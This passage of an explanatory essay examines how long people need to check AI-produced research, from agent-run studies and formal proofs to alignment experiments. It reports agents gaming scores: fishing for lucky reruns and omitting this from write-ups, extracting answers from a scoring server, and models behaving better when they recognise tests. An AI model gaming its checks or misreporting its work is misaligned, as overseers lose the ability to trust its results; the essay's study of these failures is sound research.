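| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
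| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

Overall, the auditor, a 2025 model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), was right 51% of the time with the paper alone and 74% with all the material. Even with the logs, it missed a third of the cases of selection by test score. A newer model or a human expert might do better in both conditions.

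### When the agent chooses the whole study

In open-ended research, an agent also has to decide what evidence would answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

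The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments, without human help. The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent studied how to detect that new data differ from what a model was built to handle. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this "a huge leap". The other agent studied personality traits in language models, using five traits that it seemed to have picked by hand and a measure that may have been circular. David Africa, who reviewed that paper, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices".

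Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every figure. Rerunning the code would therefore have reproduced the results of two papers whose conclusions didn't follow. People who had already spent months on the same questions needed days of work to judge the papers. They may have preferred their own approach, and they knew AI had written the papers. But when the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

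Weak links between evidence and conclusions also appear outside machine learning. The Science News article *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study of 619 reasoning tasks, such as working out which chemicals a solution contains. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and made unsupported claims in 53%. The study didn't include models trained specifically to reason step by step, so current agents may do better.

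*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test with a clearer measure of success. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way to train a model. The target was the improvement that human researchers had achieved with a technique neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of that improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help.

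Both models reported better results than this, because they had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If the scores of identical runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how original the methods were. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of such an agent's research carefully, which makes the agent less useful.

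These agents inflated their results and those of Kirgis and colleagues didn't, possibly because Epoch AI asked its agents to beat a baseline on measured scores. Such scores make work quick to check, but they also give an agent something to exploit. This is only a guess, because the models and tasks differed too. Quality is still a problem with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two newer ones in its title, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from its own work.

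### Which checks are cheap

Now that agents can do most of the work, rerunning the code and comparing the output with a published number takes minutes of a researcher's time. Printing the number of cases left after each exclusion also takes minutes, and would have exposed the missing patient in the walking example. Setting the number of training runs in advance and averaging over all of them takes computing time but little human time, and it removes the advantage of lucky runs.

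Researchers can also prevent selective reporting fairly quickly if they act before seeing any results. They can write down the main analysis and the rule for reaching a verdict, have the agent log everything it runs, and then check the verdict against the rule. This takes perhaps half an hour, whereas reconstructing from the logs why an agent preferred one of 53 estimates could take a day.

An agent can also run every combination of the reasonable choices. Six choices with two options each make 64 analyses, which a computer can often finish in about an hour. If all 64 results agree, the researcher has little reason to argue about any of the six choices. If they disagree, someone has to decide which analyses fit the question. Counting the positive results isn't enough, because 40 of the 64 analyses might share the same bad comparison. The 64 also leave out any choice that nobody thought of.

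To check an analysis, a researcher has to decide what should be compared and whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which means redoing the thinking behind the study. Suppose an analysis takes ten hours by hand, four for these decisions and six for the code. Even if an agent writes the code instantly, a researcher who still works through the decisions gets a speedup of at most 2.5×. A researcher who only spends half an hour reading the agent's reasons gets a speedup of 20×, but is likely to accept choices they would have rejected if they had thought the problem through.

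AI reviewers may reduce those four hours. In the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including the hand-picked traits and the conclusion drawn from a few failed signals. But they listed these among many minor complaints, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. A researcher with such a list still needs to know the subject well enough to recognise which flaw invalidates the study. It is harder to say how far to trust an AI reviewer that finds nothing serious, because both papers in the trial were bad and the agents' own reviewer never approved a draft of either.

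## What it costs to check an AI-produced proof

Mathematicians have fewer choices to argue about than data analysts, who may have to decide which patients to exclude, for example. Once mathematicians agree on what a theorem states, a proof either establishes it or doesn't. But checking the proof can take minutes or months, depending largely on the form of the result.

### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

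One counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that something always holds. In July 2026, a counterexample found with AI disproved the famous Jacobian conjecture.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, one map turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*). It has an inverse, because you can recover *x* by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. A map's Jacobian determinant at a point is a number calculated from the map's rates of change there. If it isn't zero, the map has an inverse near that point. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has an inverse that works everywhere.

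Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual post on X after finding it with the AI model Claude Fable 5. The map takes three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and returns these three:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

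The map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't have an inverse. At the second point, *xy* is −3/2, so the first line comes to −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4, and the other two lines come to zero. The only other thing to confirm is that the determinant is constant, and multiplying it out gives −2.

Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was much harder. In a general map of this size, 1,329 coefficients of the determinant would have to vanish, but each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. (Tao's post gives 1,299, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect his argument.) Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the map.

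Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes short Mathematica code that fully checks the counterexample. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with the proof assistant Isabelle, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. Checking the counterexample, like checking the factors of an RSA number, doesn't require knowing how the AI system found it.

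### A proof that experts have to read

Most results, including some disproofs, don't come with an object that anyone can test by calculation. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the greatest possible number grows only slightly faster than *n*. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Because the conjecture is about growth, no single arrangement of points could refute it. The disproof needed an infinite series of ever larger arrangements, and an argument that they contain enough pairs one unit apart.

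Somebody has to read such an argument to check it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in May 2026 that nine outside mathematicians had verified this one. Proofs in ordinary language leave out steps that specialists can fill in, so a reader needs to know the field well enough to tell a routine omission from a gap. A whole field can miss a gap for years, as happened with Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem.

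The checking can still be well worth the time. If each of the nine spent 40 hours on the proof (an invented figure), the total would be 360 hours, or nine weeks of one person's work, for a problem that had been open for 80 years. The gain is much smaller for the minor results that make up most of a mathematician's daily work. If a lemma takes three hours to prove by hand and two hours to check, the speedup can't exceed 1.5×.

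### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant takes over the reading of the steps once the definitions, the theorem and the proof are in its formal language. Here is a very small theorem in Lean:

```
theorem apply_rule (P Q : Prop) (h₁ : P → Q) (h₂ : P) : Q := h₁ h₂
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. *P* and *Q* are claims, `h₁` is the assumption that *P* implies *Q*, `h₂` is the assumption that *P* is true, and the conclusion is *Q*. The proof, `h₁ h₂`, applies the first assumption to the second. Lean confirms that `h₁` needs a proof of *P*, that `h₂` is one, and that the result is a proof of *Q*. Lean would reject `h₂ h₁`, because `h₂` isn't an implication and so can't be applied to anything.

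A proof assistant accepts a proof only if a small core program, the kernel, has checked it. A long proof may contain a huge number of steps, most of them produced by an AI system or by search tools built into the proof assistant. The AI system and the search tools can be unreliable without doing harm, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, explains that trust then rests on the kernel and the statement being proved, not on the AI model that wrote the proof.

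An agent can easily get around the kernel in two ways. It can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or it can declare the theorem as a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a person can rule out both tricks in seconds. Hickey's project allowed only Lean's three standard axioms.

### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose an economist asks an AI system to prove that a certain function is convex, which means that its graph never rises above a straight line joining two of its points. The AI system writes this definition:

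```
def IsConvex (f : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ (x y : ℝ) (t : ℕ), 0 ≤ t → t ≤ 1 →
    f (t * x + (1 - t) * y) ≤ t * f x + (1 - t) * f y
```

The last line compares the height of the graph with the height of the straight line at a point between *x* and *y*, and *t* determines which point. The definition has one wrong symbol, which makes *t* a natural number (ℕ) instead of a real number (ℝ). As a result, *t* can only be 0 or 1, when it should be able to take any value from 0 to 1. At 0 the last line reduces to *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*y*), and at 1 to *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*). Both are true of every function, so under this definition every function is convex.

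The AI system can now prove that −*x*² is convex, and the kernel will accept the proof because every step is valid. But the claim is false under the usual definition. The graph of −*x*² has height −1 at *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, but it rises to 0 in between, above the line joining those two points. A reader would probably notice the mistake with such a familiar function. If the function were a firm's expected profit under a complicated pricing rule, the reader would see the word `IsConvex` in the theorem and have no reason to doubt it.

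A quick way to test a definition of convexity is to ask the AI system to prove that a function known not to be convex is convex. If it succeeds, the definition is wrong. Like the deliberately broken controls for experiment code, this test depends on someone thinking of the right control.

Hickey uses a more general method. For each theorem, the agents write a "certificate", a restatement in simpler terms, and prove in Lean that the theorem implies it. For the example above, the certificate might state that the graph's height halfway between any two points is at most the average of its heights at those points. Nobody could derive this statement from the faulty definition, because the statement is false for −*x*². A person who understands the certificate can rely on what it states, and only that, without reading the definitions behind the theorem.

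A much more important theorem raised a milder version of this problem. In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five experts a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The committee kept the proof private during its review. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the proof's definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

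By 25 November, the committee had finished with this first submission. Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question was whether the theorem OpenAI had proved was the one it had announced. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which no proof assistant would detect.

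This took five experts several weeks, although the committee hasn't said how many hours they worked. Most theorems should be easier to review, because they use definitions that people have already formalised and checked.

### What people still did in two projects

*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes an attempt to make formal proofs available to researchers who don't know Lean. An AI agent reads a paper on economics and computation, translates its definitions and theorems into Lean, and writes the proofs. By July 2026, Garg had formalized 20 papers and part of another four without writing a line of Lean. The project contained 986,391 lines of code.

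Nobody needs to read most of that code. The agent puts each paper's definitions and theorem statements in a separate, short file, and a review page displays every formal statement next to the original. To help with the comparison, one AI model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another judges whether the two versions match. Garg warns that these judges may repeat the agent's mistakes because the same AI system runs them.

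People had reviewed only ten of the 704 statements in the 20 completed papers, all from one paper. At ten minutes each, the rest would take about 116 hours, or roughly six hours per paper. That is far less time than it would take to read almost a million lines, but the reviewer has to understand Lean. Garg admits to having trouble telling whether the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method of learning by trial and error, is correct.

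Checking a paper's own statements isn't always enough either. One of the theorems states that a function is convex, using a definition from the shared library. Somebody has to check that definition too, though Garg doesn't report that it is wrong. One careful check would be enough for every paper that uses it.

According to Garg, errors are most common in translation. For example, a formal statement may assume something that the agent was supposed to prove. Garg also spent time watching the agent on the early papers and stepping in when it got stuck. In one case, it wrote long sections of proof to handle a possible zero denominator, which the paper's assumptions already ruled out.

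The project also provides some evidence about how well people check ordinary proofs. Garg found no fatal mistakes in the papers, most of which had been peer reviewed, but did find unstated assumptions, a bound that seems to be off by a factor of two, and true theorems with incorrect proofs. Referees had either missed these faults or considered them too small to mention.

Hickey, a specialist in formal methods who could already read formal statements, directed five long-running AI agents for 37 days as they formalised known results in number theory and designed a computer chip. The agents wrote more than 320,000 lines of Lean for the mathematics alone. Hickey reviewed none of the proofs, but decided what the agents should prove, ruled on major design decisions in 20 recorded meetings, and did nine checks of sources that only a person with access to the paper or a supplier's website could do.

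This still took 37 hours and 21 minutes of Hickey's time over the last five days or so, nearly eight hours a day. That includes giving instructions and simply watching, so it doesn't measure how long the checking took. The agents added about 57,000 lines of Lean in the same period, far more than one person could have read carefully.

Hickey's error ledger records 255 numbered errors in the mathematical work, caught between 7 and 20 July by the kernel and by agents checking one another. Some agents had claimed more than their measurements supported, cited outdated sources or made mistakes in theorem statements. Hickey had classified only the first 78 errors, so we can't tell from the ledger which kind was most common. We can't get a detection rate from it either.

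No incorrect proof entered the record, but this is little evidence of the agents' reliability, since the kernel would have rejected any incorrect proof they submitted. Proof checking also didn't cover the whole project. In the first chip design Hickey submitted, only 288 of the 902 memory elements came from designs checked in Lean. Towards the end, the agents also discovered that two results Hickey had believed to be the first of their kind already had public predecessors.

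Hickey's main conclusion is that machine checking is worthwhile when AI produces the work, because one person could not otherwise supervise so much of it. This is plausible, but the project includes no comparison with similar work done without formal proofs. Hickey tried to measure how much verification added to the cost, but a second run changed the resulting ratio by a factor of 52, and Hickey withdrew it the same day. Hickey is also an expert, so we can't infer from the project how long a typical researcher would need.

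### The load on reviewers at STOC 2027

Most papers still contain proofs in ordinary language, and the people who have to read these proofs are often not the ones who saved time by using AI. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*. The public list for 2027, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, contains 1,665. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 programme committee members, and each paper normally needs several reviews, although outside reviewers help.

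AI may not be responsible for the whole increase, but the committee believes AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. It predicted 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. The list is longer than that range even with the rules in place.

Under the new rules, each author may submit at most five papers. Authors can't be anonymous, and STOC's *Call for Papers* requires them to post their papers publicly and disclose any substantial use of AI. Because the papers are public, reviewers can give them to an AI model without breaching confidentiality. Reviewers may use AI to help check proofs, but they remain responsible for their verdicts.

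The most unusual rule requires every paper to have a 20- to 30-minute video in which one of its authors explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* permit reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but watching one takes far less time than reading a long proof.

A video tests whether an author understands the work, which is only a proxy for whether the proof is right. An author can explain a wrong proof well or a correct one badly. The rule makes more sense as a way to shift work onto the author. An author who had AI write a paper now has to learn the proof well enough to present it, which takes up some of the time the AI saved.

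Garg imagines that every paper submitted to a conference like STOC may soon come with an AI-generated Lean proof. Reviewers could then concentrate on the definitions and theorem statements, but they would still have to decide which of 1,665 correct papers to accept.

### Whether a proof is useful before anyone understands it

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners also wrote about understanding in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration published in September 2026. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent many years studying and simplifying the solution, until students could learn it from a textbook.

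The medallists fear that AI will break this connection. If it determines whether statements are true or false faster than people can absorb the results, it may use up good problems without producing the ideas that would have led to new ones. They also object that companies often announce results hastily, without a proper write-up or credit for earlier work.

In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen concludes that formally verified AI proofs give mathematicians more to build on. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the purpose of mathematics, but points out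 that universities and journals have spent decades rewarding people for how many papers they produce.

Part of the disagreement is about what mathematics is for. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, thinks some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others mainly want understanding and value problems as a means to it. He sees room for both. Measuring checking time can't settle which group is right, but a mathematician's aim can greatly affect how much time AI saves them. Someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true can use it as soon as the kernel has accepted the proof and a person has confirmed the statement (and, for a theorem about AI systems, that its assumptions fit real ones). Someone who wants to learn from the proof also has to spend time studying it.

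The Jacobian counterexample illustrates the difference. Anyone who had run the calculation could immediately stop trying to prove the conjecture in three dimensions. But Tao, who signed the declaration, wrote that the bare formulas looked like "a massive miracle", and worked through a much longer argument to explain them. The idea is to multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any one of them can be the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic. So three different pairs give the same cubic, which is why three points in the counterexample have the same output. Tao still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one crucial step. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions, and anyone hoping to adapt the counterexample to that case will probably need to know why it works.

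## Alignment research tasks that are cheap to check

Alignment researchers write experiment code, analyse data and sometimes prove theorems, so checking AI-written work takes them the same kinds of effort as it takes other scientists. Some train models to stop deceiving or flattering users. Others build tests for such behaviour, study the computations inside a model, or look for ways to supervise models that know more than their supervisors. Some work mainly on paper, asking how future systems might go wrong and what evidence would show that a system is safe.

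### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people can check it. In "number go up" work, researchers try to improve a clear metric. A team that wants a model to flatter users less can measure how often it agrees with false statements, change the training and measure again. Once the measurement exists, a person can check a new method in minutes.

In what Carlsmith calls normal science, researchers run an experiment and then interpret the result. For example, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned more generally. Anyone can repeat the training to check this result. Explaining it is harder, but rival explanations often predict different results in further experiments. Carlsmith thinks people can judge such work about as well as they judge physics or biology. Alignment researchers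 even have an advantage, because they can experiment on a model's behaviour and internals at the speed of a computer.

Carlsmith defines conceptual research as work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, because neither experiments nor formal methods can settle it when they need to judge it. Carlsmith's examples include overall plans for building advanced AI safely and attempts to define agency. The category depends on how people can check the work, not on how much abstract thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science here because it made testable predictions. Some alignment questions have moved out of the category. Researchers discussed deceptive AI systems on paper for years, and can now test some of those ideas on real models.

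### Five tasks with quick checks

The quickest checks compare the output with something researchers prepared in advance, such as a score, a planted answer or a formal statement. The times in this table are rough guesses, because the studies of these tasks didn't time the people checking.

| Task | Check | Human time | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a tool that measures a behaviour | Compare its scores with human labels, and try it on models that have the behaviour on purpose | A day or two per tool | Whether the test conversations resemble real use |
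| Running a standard training or test pipeline | Reproduce a known score and read a few examples | Under an hour | Silent errors in the new parts, and whether the experiment was worth running |
| Finding a behaviour planted in a test model | Compare the guess with the planted behaviour | Minutes | Whether the same search would find behaviours nobody planted |
| Improving a method against a fixed score | Score it on data the agent hasn't seen | Minutes per method, after days or weeks of preparation | Whether the score reflects what people care about |
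| Proving a formal lemma | Run the proof assistant and read the statement | Minutes to hours per statement | Whether the assumptions fit real AI systems |

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) shows how to check a tool that measures model behaviour. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions. AI models invent scenarios that might bring it out, play them through with the model under test and score each conversation from 1 to 10. The team built tests for four behaviours in a few days.

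To check the scores, the team labelled 40 conversations by hand, which would take less than seven hours at ten minutes each. The best scoring model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human ones. The team also instructed models to display ten quirks. For nine of them, the tool gave clearly higher scores to the instructed models than to ordinary ones. The exception was self-promotion. The tool was right to report no difference there, since the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, but people had to read the conversations to find that out.

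A tool can pass both checks and still give unstable results. When Gupta and colleagues changed how much the evaluating model reasoned, the ranking of four Claude models by bias towards themselves shifted considerably, although the least biased model stayed almost the same.

Standard pipelines are easier to check because researchers usually know roughly what they should produce, such as a model's published score. *Athanor* (2026) describes agents that carried out all of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, for about $12,000 in computing and model costs. This approach only works for behaviour that a computer can score. The agents' clearest limitation was that their ideas weren't varied enough.

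Researchers can easily check whether an investigator has found a model's hidden behaviour if they planted it themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to confess it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, which another AI model compared with the planted behaviour. The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has a second AI model write many texts for the tested model to continue.

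Auditing a real model would take much more human time, because there is no answer key. A run counts as a success if any of the ten guesses is right, so a person would have to check all ten. Even with the best tool, all ten would be wrong in 42% of runs. Behaviours that arise in ordinary training may also be harder to find than planted ones. Even among planted behaviours, average success ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest, depending on how the team planted and concealed the behaviour.

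Formal lemmas are less common in alignment research. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) announced a Lean proof of a fairly simple theorem about debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge reach the right answer. As with any Lean proof, a person still has to read the theorem's statement. *Lean Atlas* (2026) presents software that shortens this reading by leaving out definitions that matter only to the proof and can't change the theorem's meaning.

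*Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes the work left for people as knowing what they actually want. In alignment, people also need to know whether a theorem applies in practice. A proof assistant could check a proof that the honest side wins every debate if the judge makes no mistakes, but it can't determine how often real judges make mistakes.

### Leike's case that much of alignment is measurable

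In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike lists several areas where researchers have made progress measurable. For control, which means preventing harm even from a misaligned AI system, they use automated red-teaming, in which AI systems attack the safeguards. They use automated auditing to measure the alignment of released models, and a score called performance gap recovered to measure methods of supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors. For other areas, Leike suggests writing a detailed scoring guide and refining it until AI researchers can't easily do well on it without producing something interesting.

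In an automated audit, an AI model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving. Another model scores the conversation. With Petri, the auditing tool Anthropic developed, people then review only the most concerning conversations. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

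Leike calls automated auditing very imperfect but the best overall measure of alignment so far. By this measure, Claude models improved greatly between May and November 2025. Fairly simple additions to the training data almost eliminated one problem, harmful actions by agents in scenarios such as a threatened shutdown.

A model may behave better in an audit if it recognises the test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that audits for cheating on coding tasks were easy to tell from real use, with an average realism score of 4.6%. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised the score to 32.8% but didn't significantly change how often the models cheated. This is mildly reassuring, but only about one behaviour. Leike also thinks that recognising tests explains little of the improvement in audit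 results. When Anthropic removed a data set that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, the model became both less aware and less misaligned. If awareness had been hiding a lot of bad behaviour, lowering awareness should have made the audit results worse.

By January 2026, Claude was doing much of the alignment team's work besides coding. It ran standard training and testing workflows mostly by itself, carried out audits and did most of the transcript reading. Claude models since 3.7 Sonnet had also passed the team's interview for brainstorming research ideas.

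In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If a team with a quarter fewer people gets as much done with AI as the full team would without it, AI makes each person 1.33 times as productive. This is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff estimated in March 2026. The tools improved in between, and the managers may have valued them more highly than their answers suggest, but the difference is another reason to be careful with people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

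Leike accepts that AI systems may lack research taste and proposes to make up for it by having them try many things, including some that a researcher with better taste would skip. Researchers would then filter the findings and have the models replicate the most interesting ones many times.

Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 20 work. The test passes all 20, but it also passes 5% of the other 980 by luck, which is 49. Only 20 of the 69 ideas that pass, or 29%, work. If the agents repeat the test on these 69, the 20 good ideas pass again along with two or three lucky ones, so almost 90% of the remaining ideas work. A person then has about 22 results to study instead of 1,000.

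But replication removes only errors due to chance. As a reader pointed out in reply to Leike, agents that share a mistaken assumption will repeat it in every replication. Filtering for interesting findings also requires some of the research taste that the models supposedly lack.

### Performance gap recovered

To study how people could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, researchers let a weak AI model play the part of the person. The weak model labels some examples and a stronger model learns from those labels. The researchers then see how far the stronger model surpasses its teacher. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

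(strong model's score with weak labels − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong model gets 80% right after training on correct labels. If the strong model gets 65% right after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 5 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.25. The PGR is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak model, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels.

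### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to find methods with a higher PGR. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The weak model had half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the strong one had four billion.

The agents worked in separate computing environments but shared findings and code. Each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. They had no access to the correct labels. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. Agents could do this without limit.

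Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days. In the example above, this would mean getting 79.4% right instead of 64.6%. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Another team of nine agents, without the different starting suggestions, settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score.

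The human baseline is easy to beat. Two people working eight hours a day would work 112 hours in seven days, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they adjusted published methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The result shows that agents can make fast progress on such a problem, but not that they do better than people with the same time and freedom.

### How the agents gamed the score

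The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which Wen and colleagues had predicted. In a mathematics task where models had to judge whether answers were right, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it relied on that answer and ignored the weak teacher. In a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Agents also trained models from many random starting points and kept those that happened to score highest.

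Some agents extracted correct labels from the scoring server. An agent submitted two sets of predictions that differed in a single answer, and the set with the higher PGR contained the correct answer. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. Limiting the number of submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

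Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries. A researcher therefore can't check a method by its score alone. Somebody has to look at how the method works and test it on data the agents couldn't query while developing it.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The team did this with two of the agents' methods, moving them from the chat task to mathematics and coding. The team could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding, apparently because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate there.

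Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system. The method had reached 0.78 on the chat task, but here it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they didn't adapt it well enough. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them. Each new setting therefore needs its own check, and a check on a large production model costs far more than one on a small model.

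Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. This supports the claim that AI helps most where checking takes little effort, but they don't report any hours. The comparison also leaves out the time the team spent beforehand choosing data sets, tuning baselines and removing patterns that would have made cheating easy. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is replacing proposing and carrying out ideas as the main bottleneck.

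### A follow-up on ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied the same approach to problems closer to those of released models, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train each failure out of small models.

The scoring was harder to game this time. Agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and the score was the geometric mean of the improvements. If a method closes half the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary mean is 33% but the geometric mean is zero. Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

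For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, so the variety of tests seems to matter.

The team also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that these ideas covered, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the training hardware, compared with $150 for a researcher. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

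The agents tried 1,601 methods. Before seeing any results, an agent had to write a short paper on each method, and an AI monitor compared the paper with the code. At 15 minutes per paper, a person would need about 400 hours to read them all, but only two and a half hours to read the ten winning ones. Another AI check after the runs found cheating in 39 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The true figure may be higher, because the model that confirmed the cheating also ran the agents and might overlook the same things.

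In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, it had raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimising for audits with Petri, the same tool that produced this score, so the result is weaker evidence of good behaviour outside those audits.

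A fixed score makes research easy to check, but it doesn't guarantee that AI will do it well. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) tested agents on six machine learning tasks with fixed scores. The agents matched or beat the best human method in 10 of 72 set-ups, and eight of those were on the same task.

### What the scores may miss

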